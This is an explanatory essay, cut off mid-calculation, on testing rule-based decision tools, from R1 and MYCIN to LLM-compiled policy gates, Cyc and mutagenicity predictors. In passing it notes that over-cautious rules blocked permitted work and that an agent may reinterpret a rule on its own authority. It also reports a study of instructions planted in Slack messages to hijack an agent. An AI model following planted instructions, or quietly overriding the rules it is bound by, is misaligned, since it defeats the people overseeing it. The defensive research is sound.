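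In October and November 1979, Digital tested R1 on the 50 most recently booked orders. Six experts checked the results in batches of ten. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, ten of which involved details that human configurers didn't normally work out. After each batch, McDermott corrected the rules, an engineer corrected the component descriptions, and R1 ran the failed orders again. It eventually configured all 50 correctly. The experts were extremely impressed, and people at Digital expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right soon.

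R1 went into regular use in January 1980. The person who had previously configured these systems now checked its diagrams before technicians used them. From May to the end of the year, plant staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. An engineer at Digital looked into each report, and the causes fell fairly evenly into five groups. On 100 orders, with no more than one report for each, that makes 40 reports:

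- In 8, the database described a component wrongly.
- In 8, a rule was wrong.
- In 8, a rule was missing.
- In 8, somebody had entered the order incorrectly.
- In 8, R1 was right and the person who filed the report was confused.

R1 was therefore doing better than the 40% suggests. It configured 32 of the 100 orders incorrectly, but in 8 of those cases it had been given the wrong order. The other 24 were failures of R1's own rules and data. R1 was still far from 90% correct, and McDermott writes that this disturbed many people.

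They need not have been surprised. Twelve mistakes in 50 orders, if each was in a different order, is also 24 in 100. The match is partly luck, since the five groups were only roughly equal and the program had changed a good deal in between. But the validation had measured R1's error rate quite well, and people at Digital seem to have discounted the result because McDermott had corrected those 12 mistakes. He had no way of correcting the mistakes that R1 would make on orders it had not yet met. His own worry in 1981 was that R1's supporters still thought of it as a program that somebody could finish, when it "will always make mistakes". (Digital kept adding rules for years, under the program's later name, XCON.)

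### A right answer to the wrong question

One complaint did not fit any of the five groups. In July 1980 a plant manager said that R1 would be more helpful if it stopped completing incomplete orders. McDermott was shocked, because Digital had wanted the program largely for that purpose. About 20% of orders lacked some part that the other parts needed, and R1 added it. But when the plant received such an order, it assembled what it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. R1's diagram showed the complete computer, including parts the customer had not yet ordered, so the technicians could not build from it.

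The repair took less than a month of one person's work and about 50 rules. R1 now configured each incomplete order twice, the second time leaving out any component whose prerequisites were missing.

Checking whether each configuration is correct will not reveal this kind of fault, because the configurations were correct. A benefits tool could have the same fault if it responds to a missing payslip by assuming a typical wage for the claimant's job and returning "eligible". The estimate may be sensible, but the office needs to know that the payslip is missing so that it can ask for it. At Digital, the people who used the diagrams noticed the problem, but an agent that received "eligible" would probably just pay. Before testing whether a tool's verdicts are right, a builder would do well to ask the people who will act on them what they do next.

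### What fifty clean cases can show

Suppose a tool gets all 50 fresh test cases right. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. For an error rate of 2%, that is 36%, so such a tool would often pass. For 6%, it is about 4.5%. The usual standard rules out an error rate only if it would produce this result less than 5% of the time, so the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. An office that uses the tool to decide 10,000 claims a year could be getting about 600 of them wrong.

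After *n* clean cases, an error rate of up to roughly 3/*n* is still possible. The office needs about 300 clean cases to bring that limit down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%. If experts took an hour over each case, as they did at Digital, few organisations would pay for 3,000.

This calculation holds only for cases that the rule writers have not used. R1's final score of 50 out of 50 is almost no evidence of its error rate, because McDermott had changed the rules to fit those orders. Old cases are still useful for checking changes, since a new rule can interact with existing ones and spoil verdicts that used to be right. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter on the MYCIN work, therefore recommends keeping a library of past cases and rerunning all of them after every change.

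The test cases must also resemble the ones the tool will handle. If one heating allowance claim in 200 involves a hospital stay, a random sample of 50 claims has a 78% chance of containing none. The mix of cases can also change, as it did at Digital, where by June 1980 the average order had become significantly more complex than during the validation. Testers should deliberately add rare cases, but the score then no longer estimates how often the tool will be wrong in ordinary use.

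### MYCIN passes its test

The builders of MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, deliberately chose difficult cases. They had already evaluated the program twice, with experts who knew they were judging a computer. Approval was about 75% each time. The builders had wanted 90% before anyone used the program on patients, but they did not know how a human specialist would score. Some of the evaluators' comments were about whether computers belonged in medicine.

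*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the third evaluation, a blind comparison of MYCIN with human prescribers. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten challenging cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments given by the patients' own doctors made up a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

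| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Patients' own doctors | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialists (mean of five) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but its lead was small. The best of the faculty specialists received 50 favourable ratings out of 80 and MYCIN received 52. The study is good evidence that MYCIN chose drugs about as well as Stanford's specialists did, and poor evidence that it chose better. Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as its main limitation. MYCIN's drugs covered the real infection in all ten, but ten clean cases leave a failure rate of up to about 26% possible. (The builders had also run several hundred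 other cases, under less formal conditions.)

The study also showed that the 90% target had been unrealistic, since no human prescriber came near it. Any two evaluators disagreed roughly four times in ten about whether a prescription was acceptable. Whoever sets a pass mark for a rule-based tool should first have two experienced people decide the test cases separately. If they agree on only 85% of the cases, requiring the tool to match one of them on 95% makes little sense.

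MYCIN's builders planned to test it on hospital wards but never did. They retired its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978, a year before the blinded study appeared in a medical journal as *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*. By then they understood how much work the program made for doctors. A consultation usually meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and other computers in the same building already held some of the answers. Doctors could not volunteer an important fact and had to wait for the program to reach the relevant question. Most doctors would rather have phoned a specialist. A much later review, *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality*, adds ethical concerns and the lack of personal computers to the reasons.

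An agent removes most of these obstacles. It can take sixty values from a patient's record in seconds, so tools that people found too tedious may now be practical. But a doctor typing in an answer would usually notice if it was absurd. MYCIN was designed for knowledgeable users and did little to check their answers. As a trick, the computer scientist John McCarthy once told it that a male patient's sample was amniotic fluid, and it accepted this. A tool that agents will call should reject impossible inputs, and its builder should test that it does.

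### NOMOS: a language model drafts the rules

McDermott's first 250 rules took three months. A language model can now draft rules from a written policy with a few dozen calls. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns a company's policy into a binding gate on an agent's tool calls. It works in four steps:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It must choose each condition from a list of predicates that a person has already written as code. The model runs five times.
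3. A program checks whether each proposed rule can work at all, given the tools that exist and the inputs they accept. It repairs or rejects the defective ones, merges duplicates, and keeps the rules that most of the five runs produced.
4. A program writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

When the gate is running, it takes facts only from tool results and what the user has written. It ignores any claim by the agent that the customer has agreed.

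Yu, Kim and Choi tried this on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under written policies. A fairly small model, with 26 billion parameters, proposed 79 rules for an airline and 53 for a shop. The compiler reduced these to 10 and 5, mostly by merging duplicates. But 37% of the airline proposals and 13% of the shop's had structural defects. The shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. That included the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past that point. Another proposed rule would have required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status.

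When Yu, Kim and Choi switched off all the checks for a separate batch of proposals, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work. A much larger model made the same kinds of mistake, and one of its rules would have blocked every call in the airline system.

A rule can also run and still be wrong. A third policy, for a phone company, requires checking that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The rule passed all the structural checks, but Yu, Kim and Choi caught it by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which an agent with no gate had completed its task. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

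Replay takes little effort. It checks rules against successful conversations, much as McDermott checked R1's output by showing it to an expert. But it flags a rule only if the rule would have refused at least 90% of the calls to some tool, so it would miss a rule that wrongly refuses one customer in twenty.

With the finished gates, the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline system and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the shop. A looser reading of when a customer has confirmed a change lowers the starting figures to 36.8% and 13.6%, but the gates still reduce violations. The agent also completed somewhat more of the airline tasks and about as many of the shop tasks as before.

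Yu, Kim and Choi calculated these percentages by counting violations with a second set of rules, which they had written by hand. At first this set gave the shop's gate a violation rate of 3.3%. Then an audit found two situations that the handwritten rules didn't cover, including a refund to the wrong card. The compiled rules didn't cover them either, so the gate had allowed these violations and the checker had missed them. Once the handwritten rules covered both situations, the measured rate more than doubled.

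The airline's rules had a similar problem. Its policy says that customers cannot modify basic economy flights, but it lets them change cabin if they keep the same flights. The rule a model compiled from this policy blocked both kinds of change, and so did the rule a person wrote by hand. In a replay, the handwritten set therefore agreed with all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals, including some that were wrong. Yu, Kim and Choi found the mistake by having another language model review a sample of refusals and then checking its objections themselves. Because a person and a model can make the same mistake when they turn a policy into rules, the answers to test cases should come from someone who decides such cases for a living and works from the facts, not from a second encoding of the text.

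In another set of tests, attackers planted instructions in the messages that an agent read while working in the office chat program Slack. A gate that let the agent write only to people and places the user had named cut the attack success rate from 70.5% to zero. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when not under attack from 90.5% to 14.3%, because much normal work in Slack involves names that the agent finds by reading. The rules worked as intended, but an office with this gate would get little use from the agent, just as the plant could not use the orders that R1 completed.

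### interwhen: proofs and failures

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model more freedom. Claude Opus 4.7 reads the policy and, for each rule, writes a small program called a verifier and a note of when to run it. One retail rule requires the refund for a cancelled order to go back to the original source of payment. When the agent tries to cancel an order, the verifier checks that the refund's destination matches that source. A parser or a small language model supplies the values. If the verifier finds a violation, the agent receives an explanation and tries again. After five failed corrections, the system stops and returns no solution.

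In one version, the model writes in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It produces a formal specification of the policy, then the verifiers, then a proof that each verifier matches its part of the specification. The proof covers every possible input, which no number of test cases can do. But a person still has to read the specification and decide whether it matches the policy. The proof does not address the first of the three levels of error that Simpson and colleagues distinguish, and it covers only part of the second, formalisation. If the specification wrongly barred basic economy passengers from changing cabin, Lean would still accept a proof that the verifier matched it.

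Bhat and colleagues tested the verifiers on the phone company tasks from τ²-bench, with a 30-billion-parameter model as the agent:

| Verifiers in use | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Written from the policy | 42% |
| The same, plus rules learned from the agent's failures | 71% |
| The same, plus a check that the agent has taken every step the task calls for | 88% |

The written policy accounts for 10 points of the improvement and the study of failures for 29. For instance, the policy allowed an agent to add "at most 2GB" of data to a customer's plan, while the tasks required exactly 2GB. Even a verifier with a flawless proof would have approved 1GB. Bhat and colleagues found the discrepancy by reviewing a few of the agent's attempts, much as Digital's experts had reviewed R1's diagrams. The 71% is a fair forecast for new cases only if those attempts came from tasks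 that were not scored. Otherwise, some of the gain comes from testing the agent on the same cases used to correct it, as with R1's 50 out of 50.

A vague policy made the verifiers overly cautious on one benchmark. The policy warns against calling tools before obtaining the necessary information, but doesn't say which information is necessary. The agent's safety score rose from 49% to 58%, but its helpfulness fell on tasks it could have completed safely.

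### What is left of R1's five causes

A compiler like NOMOS would have prevented some of the 8 reports in every 100 orders that came from wrong rules. It is hard to say how many, because many of the errors its checks catch are ones the language model has just introduced. A person writing the authentication rule by hand would be unlikely to stop the customer from authenticating. Subtler errors, like the one about basic economy, get through whether a person or the model writes the rules.

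Missing rules are as much of a problem as before. NOMOS drew proposals from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline's policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop's. Neither NOMOS nor interwhen can extract a rule that the policy leaves out, and neither detects or corrects wrong data. If the airline's database lists a passenger's ticket as basic economy by mistake, the gate will apply the rule for basic economy.

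Bad input has become less of a problem in one respect, because an agent can't get past a gate that ignores its claims just by asserting what the rule requires. Bhat and colleagues also found no errors in the values their system extracted from about 14,600 tool calls. But a tool call already labels each of its values. Reading a claimant's income from a photographed payslip is harder, and closer to what the clerks at Digital did when they entered orders.

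Mistaken complaints about rules still occur, and some now come from language models. When Yu, Kim and Choi audited their handwritten rules, the model they used as a judge disagreed with the rules on 77 of 159 calls. In 30 of these the judge had the facts wrong, and 43 were about how to interpret the policy. Only three revealed real gaps in the rules, but those gaps doubled the shop's violation rate, and somebody had to go through all 77 disagreements to find them.

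Compiling the airline's rules took 40 model calls, which cost $1.02 with the larger model and only the expense of running a local machine with the smaller one. The work of checking rules has not shrunk nearly as much. A builder who saves three months on writing rules could spend a week or two of that time going through recent cases one at a time with people who know the work, as Digital's six experts did, and then repeat the review with cases that nobody has used to fix anything.

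## Finding the cases in which a sound rule gives a wrong verdict

A rule can match the policy it came from, pass every test and still give a wrong verdict. The case may have a feature that the rule's writers didn't anticipate, such as the heating allowance claimant's hospital stay. Or the rule may suit the case, but someone entered a fact incorrectly. In both situations the verdict looks like any other, so the agent can't tell from it that this one is less reliable.

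### A patient with cholera

The best-known example of an unforeseen case comes from *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984). If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera drains the body of fluid, and the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

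The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about what each treatment would do to a patient, but the rules, though not false, recorded only which drugs went with which findings. McCarthy's *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, explains that MYCIN did not predict how a patient would fare. It therefore could not represent a patient losing fluid while the drug was working.

MYCIN's vocabulary covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. A closed vocabulary is fairly safe when a term falls entirely outside it. Researchers identified the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and a doctor who typed in its name got the reply "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but let the doctor know to look elsewhere. Cholera was more dangerous because the program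 accepted the word, even though its builders had written the rules for blood infections and meningitis. A reviewer can look for this fault by checking, for each value a tool accepts, whether the rule writers had such a case in mind.

Rules also leave out the reasons behind them. McCarthy points out that a fact written as a rule can be used only as one step in a particular procedure. Someone who knows that gravel crunches underfoot can use this to explain a noise, avoid making one, or predict that the dog will bark. The rule that a claimant must have lived in the district for twelve continuous months can only be used to decide who is resident. The council presumably wanted to keep the allowance for people whose home is in the district, but this purpose isn't in the program, so the program can't use it to excuse a hospital stay.

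A program that by default treats whatever it cannot prove as false turns a gap in its rules into a definite answer. It refuses anyone omitted from rules that list the conditions for eligibility, and clears anything omitted from rules that list dangers. People who are refused may complain, but nobody complains about being cleared, so gaps in a safety tool can stay hidden for much longer.

This would do little harm if the tool could report when a case lay beyond its rules. Bobrow and colleagues warned in 1986 that single-task systems like MYCIN often contain no statement of the limits of their knowledge. If those limits were recorded anywhere, it was in the documentation. McCarthy asked experts whether it would be all right to sell MYCIN to doctors for their home computers. Some thought so, provided that someone kept it up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable, because it could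 not identify its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that they were underrating the doctors, as he believed programmers always come to do with their users. A physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea too.

### Measles on a car

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gives the other famous example, a hypothetical case in which someone describes a rusty ten-year-old car to a program for diagnosing skin diseases, and the program mistakes the reddish spots for measles. The slides for Lenat's 2019 talk, *The Promise and Limitations of AI*, list some of the questions such a program might ask, including whether there are spots on the body, what colour they are, and whether there are more on the trunk than elsewhere. The program then diagnoses measles with 92.71% confidence.

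A rusty car could pass all three questions, and the confidence figure would not reveal the mistake, because the program calculates it from the same rules and answers. The figure may show how strongly such spots indicate measles in a patient, but it does not show whether the spots are on a patient.

Lenat and Feigenbaum compared an expert system's competence to a high plateau with a cliff at the edge. People fall off too, but their plateau is much broader and the drop is gentler, because they can fall back on layers of more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, then experience with the manufacturer's other products, then a comparison with leaks in water pipes. If all of these fail, the engineer can turn the device off and on again or hit it.

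They also estimated that building the plateau takes between 50 and 1,000 rules for ordinary competence in many useful tasks, and about as many again to get most of the way to full expertise. The later rules deal with rare cases, so each one is useful less often. This is probably one reason even well-made tools remain brittle. A builder with a budget will stop adding rules when most new ones make no difference to last month's cases, which leaves the strange cases uncovered.

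### Cyc

Lenat's solution to brittleness was to give programs the general knowledge that people fall back on. He began the Cyc project in 1984. In its founding paper, *CYC* (1985), Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd named brittleness on unforeseen problems as one of the two major limitations in building large software. They planned to encode 400 sample articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, together with everything a reader would already need to know to understand them. They expected the project to take ten years.

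According to *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), after eleven years and about 100 person-years of work, Cyc had roughly 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten assertions. The assertions were facts that encyclopedias leave out, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

Cyc's builders soon ran into brittleness at this level as well. One assertion was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, but the heart is visible during heart surgery, and neither is visible in the dark. The builders decided to treat each assertion as true only by default, and only in contexts with stated assumptions, such as that there is enough light and the people involved are healthy and can see. To use an assertion in another context, the program had to carry over any assumptions the two contexts did not share.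 When assertions conflicted, it compared the arguments for and against a conclusion instead of doing arithmetic with certainty factors. This improved on MYCIN because the program now included the limits of each piece of knowledge, though somebody still had to think of each assumption and write it down.

Lenat hoped that a million assertions would be enough for Cyc to start learning by reading in the mid-1990s, but it never did so on anything like the scale he had in mind. In a test described in a mailing-list message, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*, the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt found that Cyc's knowledge base recorded that bread was food but not that bread wasn't drink. In a history of the project quoted in mjtsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu concludes that Cyc failed after reaching about 30 million assertions, at a cost of about $200 million and 2,000 person-years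 of work.

MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Lenat described Cyc as essentially done and that a company called Lucid was selling its use. One project helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies, but the developers still had to add new information to the knowledge base and build a new interface for the doctors.

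Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, wrote that AI researchers on the whole saw Cyc as "a very elaborate failure". He added that its customers had paid the bills for thirty years and so were presumably satisfied, although outsiders could not tell what they were getting. Cyc is hard to evaluate. Almost everything in it is probably true, since people wrote it by hand, but the important question is how much is missing, and there is no complete list of common sense to compare it with. Anyone who reviews a rulebook has the same problem on a smaller scale, because they can inspect the written rules but can't count the missing ones.

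Cyc's history is good evidence that writing down common sense by hand takes too much work. It is weaker evidence about whether common sense would cure brittleness, because Davis could not identify a specific task on which Cyc had clearly done well or been shown not to. Language models have since learned much of the same knowledge from ordinary text. A current model would be unlikely to diagnose a car with measles, and it would recommend fluids for a cholera patient.

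An agent that calls a rule-based tool is in roughly the same position as a doctor using MYCIN. McCarthy thought MYCIN could manage without common sense as long as its user had some and knew what the program could not do. The agent can supply the common sense, but it will know the limitations of a particular council's residence rule only if somebody puts them in the tool's description.

### Describing the case to the tool

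MYCIN conducted its consultations in English, but users could type only single words or standard phrases. The program therefore didn't need to understand free text, but the doctor had to translate the patient's condition into MYCIN's terms. When an AI agent uses a rule-based tool, the agent now does this translation, often from documents written for other purposes.

Suppose the claimant who went into hospital had lived in the district for three years before that, and came back two months ago. The tool requires the number of months of unbroken residence. One agent counts from the return and enters 2. Another decides that a hospital stay isn't really a break and enters 42. The tool returns "not eligible" to the first and "eligible" to the second, applying its rules correctly both times. The second agent may well have reached the fairer result, but it changed the meaning of the rule on its own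 authority, and the log will contain only the number and the verdict.

Translation can also drop the detail that decides the case. *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* (Foster, Fowkes and colleagues, 2020) discusses a family of chemicals called carboxylic acid halides. For some of them, the result of the Ames test, the standard bacterial test for whether a chemical causes mutations, depends on the solvent. Phenylacetyl chloride tested negative in acetonitrile but positive in DMSO, another common solvent, which reacts with chemicals of this kind to form a mutagenic product. A database with one field for "Ames result" can hold only one of these results, and a program that reads that field has no information about how the solvent affected it.

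Simple mistakes can also cause wrong verdicts. If a payslip shows £400 for a week's work and the agent enters it as monthly income, a household on about £1,730 a month will be wrongly assessed as under a £1,500 limit. Comparing the facts with one another might catch the error, since something is probably wrong if the tenancy agreement shows a rent of £900. A check for impossible values would miss it, because some households do live on £400 a month. Lenat described a working prototype of Cyc that compared facts in company records, looking for employees who were hired before they were born or who were their own emergency contacts. A language model can make such comparisons without a rule for each, as long as the developer tells it to make them before it calls the tool.

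How often agents misdescribe cases depends heavily on the material. Bhat and colleagues' system extracted labelled values without error, but nearly all the mistakes in Simpson and colleagues' LegalBench tests came from tasks where the answer depended on how a model read one clause. A benefits office works from payslips and landlords' letters, so its results will probably be closer to Simpson's than to Bhat's.

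The office can measure this directly by having someone who has not seen the agent's entries fill in the tool's inputs from the documents for a couple of hundred past claims. The builder then compares the two sets field by field. Errors compound across fields as they do across predicates, so an agent that gets each value right 99% of the time would fill in all 60 values of a long MYCIN consultation correctly in only about 55% of cases. Many of the mistakes will not change the verdict, so the builder should also run the tool on both sets of inputs and count the verdicts that differ.

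The same method works on live cases. When the agent is unsure how to describe something, it can call the tool once for each plausible description. If the verdict is the same for 2 months and 42 months, the doubt doesn't matter. Otherwise, a person should decide what counts as a break. Five doubtful values with two readings each need only 32 runs, which take a rule engine very little computation. However, this catches only the doubts that the agent has noticed, so an agent that never considers whether £400 was weekly won't test both readings.

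### Derek and the missing alert

Drug safety has one of the best-developed arrangements for dealing with brittle rules, and it includes an expert system still in everyday use. Making a drug leaves traces of other chemicals in it, and some of these may damage DNA and cause cancer. ICH, a body through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical requirements, covers these impurities in its guideline M7, *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (version adopted April 2023). When nobody has tested an impurity in the laboratory, M7 recommends using two different kinds of program to predict the result of an Ames test from the chemical's structure.

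One kind is rule-based, and Derek Nexus is a leading example. Its rules, called alerts, each describe a piece of molecular structure that experts associate with mutations. Each alert comes with a written explanation, examples and known exceptions. Derek predicts a positive result if any alert matches the molecule, and a negative result otherwise.

These rules identify danger, so if one is missing, the program can clear a dangerous molecule. Lhasa, the company that makes Derek, therefore added a second step for molecules that set off no alert. The program compares the molecule's features with those of a reference set of chemicals whose Ames results are known. It marks a feature as "misclassified" if chemicals in the set that share it tested positive without setting off an alert, and as "unclassified" if no chemical in the set has it. A negative prediction with neither mark means that no alert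 matched and that the reference chemicals support the result.

Foster and colleagues, who work for Lhasa, show how this helped with a chemical they call compound 19. Derek predicted a negative result because no alert matched, but it marked one group of atoms as unclassified. Lhasa's statistical program, Sarah Nexus, returned "outside domain" because its training data didn't contain that group either. The human reviewers found no published test results for similar chemicals, but they knew that chemists use compound 19 as a reagent because it reacts readily with other molecules, so it might also react with DNA. They classed it as a probable mutagen, and the laboratory result was positive.

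Derek's formal prediction for compound 19 was "negative", with the warning beside it, and Foster and colleagues' table of results counts it as a plain negative. An agent that received only the prediction could easily have cleared a mutagen. If a tool can detect that a case is outside its rules, "outside the rules" should be one of the possible values of the verdict itself, so that a developer who connects only the verdict field still passes the warning on.

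Derek can make this comparison because it receives the whole molecule. The heating allowance tool receives only two numbers, and a value such as 2 can look ordinary even when the case is unusual. Its builder could add an input for the reason for any break in residence and have the tool compare it with the reasons in past cases. Or the agent, which has seen the hospital letter, could check the case against a written statement of scope before it calls the tool.

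M7 contains a good model for such a statement. Near the beginning it lists the products it is not intended for, including peptides, herbal products and drugs for advanced cancer. It also allows an intake of up to 1.5 micrograms a day for most unstudied impurities, which corresponds to a theoretical extra cancer risk of one in 100,000 over a lifetime, but names three groups of chemicals so potent that even less could be a significant risk. (ICH has proposed an addendum on one of these groups, the nitrosamines, according to RAPS's *ICH releases guidelines on developing medicines*.) The council could write a similar list of exclusions in an afternoon, including hospital stays, prison sentences and military postings. Unlike Derek's comparison, which can pick up a feature nobody anticipated, such a list covers only the exclusions somebody has thought of.

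A third answer, also an old one, is to have the program turn to a person for help. In the mid-1980s, Xerox built Pride, an expert system for designing the paper paths in copiers. Its constraints came with advice on how to fix a design that broke them. When the advice didn't lead to an acceptable change, the program prompted the engineer for guidance. Bobrow and colleagues explain that Pride's builders expected some design knowledge to be missing at every stage of its development.

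### A second method and a reviewer

Sarah, the statistical program, looks for patterns in a large set of test results without an expert deciding which structures matter, so it should make different mistakes from Derek. Under M7, if neither kind of program flags the impurity, the company can treat it as non-mutagenic. Experts can review any prediction, even when the programs agree, and must give their reasons if they rely on the review.

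Foster and colleagues tried both programs, and then expert review, on 17 chemicals that workshop organisers had picked because they expected ambiguous predictions. Eight of the 17 were mutagenic in the laboratory.

| Method | Mutagens caught | Mutagens missed | Non-mutagens cleared | False alarms | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derek alone | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sarah alone | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
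| Both, taking the more cautious result | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| After expert review | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Combining the programs moved two of Derek's five misses into the "no verdict" column, where a person would look at them, but it caught no additional mutagens and added two false alarms. Most of the improvement came from the reviewers, who were right about 11 chemicals, compared with eight for Derek and five for the cautious combination.

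The reviewers could do this because the programs gave them supporting information as well as a verdict. In one case Derek raised an alert for a class of chemicals called aromatic amides, with an explanation that noted some close relatives are harmless. The chemical narrowly missed the exception written into the rule, and Sarah's training data included two very similar chemicals that had tested negative. The reviewers overturned the alert, and the laboratory result was negative. The residence rule could carry a similar note explaining that its purpose is to exclude people who have only recently moved to the district. An agent or official who read it would have some basis for thinking that the hospital patient was a near miss.

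In another case, Derek found evidence for and against mutagenicity, while Sarah predicted a negative result with a confidence score of 58%, which normally corresponds to about 75% accuracy. But the score meant little because, as with the measles diagnosis, it was based on evidence about something else. None of the examples behind Sarah's prediction contained the group of atoms that Derek had flagged. The reviewers set the statistical prediction aside, and the chemical proved to be mutagenic.

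Foster and colleagues acknowledge that seventeen chemicals are too few to show how much expert review helps in general, and their employer sells both programs. These were also unusually hard cases. On several larger sets, Derek and Sarah agreed 70–85% of the time, and when they agreed they were right in up to 90% of cases. An industry white paper, *Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment*, reported how often the chemicals cleared by each company's methods were really harmless. With rule-based systems the figure was at least 78% at every company surveyed, and with added expert review it was often above 90%. Those percentages depend partly on how many mutagens were in each company's sample, but they suggest that review is worth having on ordinary cases too.

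Checking a tool against a second method takes a lot of work, though. If a benefits office did this and the two methods agreed as often as Derek and Sarah do, 10,000 claims a year would produce between 1,500 and 3,000 disagreements. A tool that can decline to give a verdict could also avoid every error by never giving one, so anyone who tests such a tool should report how many cases it decided as well as how many of those it got right.

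A second method is worth adding only if it fails on different cases from the first. Derek and Sarah work differently, yet neither had any data on the unusual group of atoms in compound 19. A language model that reads the same policy as the rule writer may be even less independent, as Yu, Kim and Choi found when a compiled rule and a handwritten one made the same mistake about basic economy tickets. For the heating allowance, a better second method would compare each claim with past claims that officials decided after seeing all the documents, since some of those officials will have dealt with a claimant who had been in hospital.

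Some cases will stay unresolved even after review. For an impurity, Foster and colleagues advise the company to test it in the laboratory or show by calculation that the manufacturing process will remove enough of it to be safe. A benefits office needs an equally definite procedure, such as sending the case to a named official who must decide within a week, because a claimant left waiting all winter is no better off than one who was refused.

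## Deciding when the agent should follow a verdict and when it should override it

When a tool is advisory, the agent must decide whether to follow or override the verdicts it disagrees with. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) showed in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* that the obvious policy of considering each verdict carefully and accepting only the good ones can produce worse decisions than accepting every verdict without thought, and even worse than having no tool.

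### How considering advice can make decisions worse

Their example has a person who solves 60% of problems correctly alone and a program that solves 70%. The person knows the program is fallible, and after some thought accepts its advice half the time. Having rejected the advice, the person has less time left for the problem and gets only 40% right. Together they solve

(0.7 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.55

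or 55% of the problems, fewer than either would alone. If the person accepts a fraction *a* of the advice, the result is 0.4 + 0.3*a*. The person would have to accept two thirds of it just to get back to 60%, and does best by accepting all of it.

An agent is rarely short of time, so it might not suffer the drop to 40%. But even without that drop, the pair would solve only 65%, less than the program's own 70%, mainly because this person is no more likely to accept good advice than bad. The pair's accuracy is therefore an average of two accuracies, which can't be higher than the better of the two.

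Lehner and colleagues defend this assumption as the sensible default. They argue that assuming otherwise means claiming that the weaker problem-solver can spot the stronger one's mistakes before working on the problem. This argument is fairly convincing when applied to someone in a hurry, but less so for an agent that has already read the claimant's documents, which may contain facts the tool never received.

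They then work out what happens if the user has some ability to discriminate:

| What the user can do | Program alone | User alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts half of all advice, good or bad | 70% | 60% | 55% |
| Accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice | 70% | 60% | 66% |
| Accepts 90% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Predicts, correctly 70% of the time, whether they can solve the problem alone | 70% | 60% | 74% |

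A user with a moderate ability to tell good advice from bad gets 66%, which beats working alone but is still worse than accepting everything. The best result comes from a user who doesn't judge the advice at all. This user decides beforehand whether to solve the problem alone, and otherwise does whatever the program recommends. (The calculation assumes that this decision takes no time and that the program's mistakes are unrelated to the user's.)

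If the user's and the program's mistakes were unrelated, at least one of the two would be right on 88% of the problems, so combining their answers well could help a lot. But if the program solves every problem the user can solve, overriding it never helps. For this reason, Lehner and colleagues doubt the popular idea that such programs should imitate human experts.

All these numbers are invented, and Lehner and colleagues don't claim that their model captures everything that happens between a user and a program. But they cite an earlier experiment in which even a rudimentary understanding of how an expert system worked dramatically improved users' performance.

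### A thousand yes-or-no verdicts

On a yes-or-no question, overriding a verdict means choosing the opposite answer, so an override is right exactly when the verdict was wrong. Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the agent overrides 100 of its verdicts.

- If 40 of those 100 verdicts were wrong, the agent corrects 40 and spoils 60. The number of right answers is 900 + 40 − 60 = 880, so accuracy falls to 88%.
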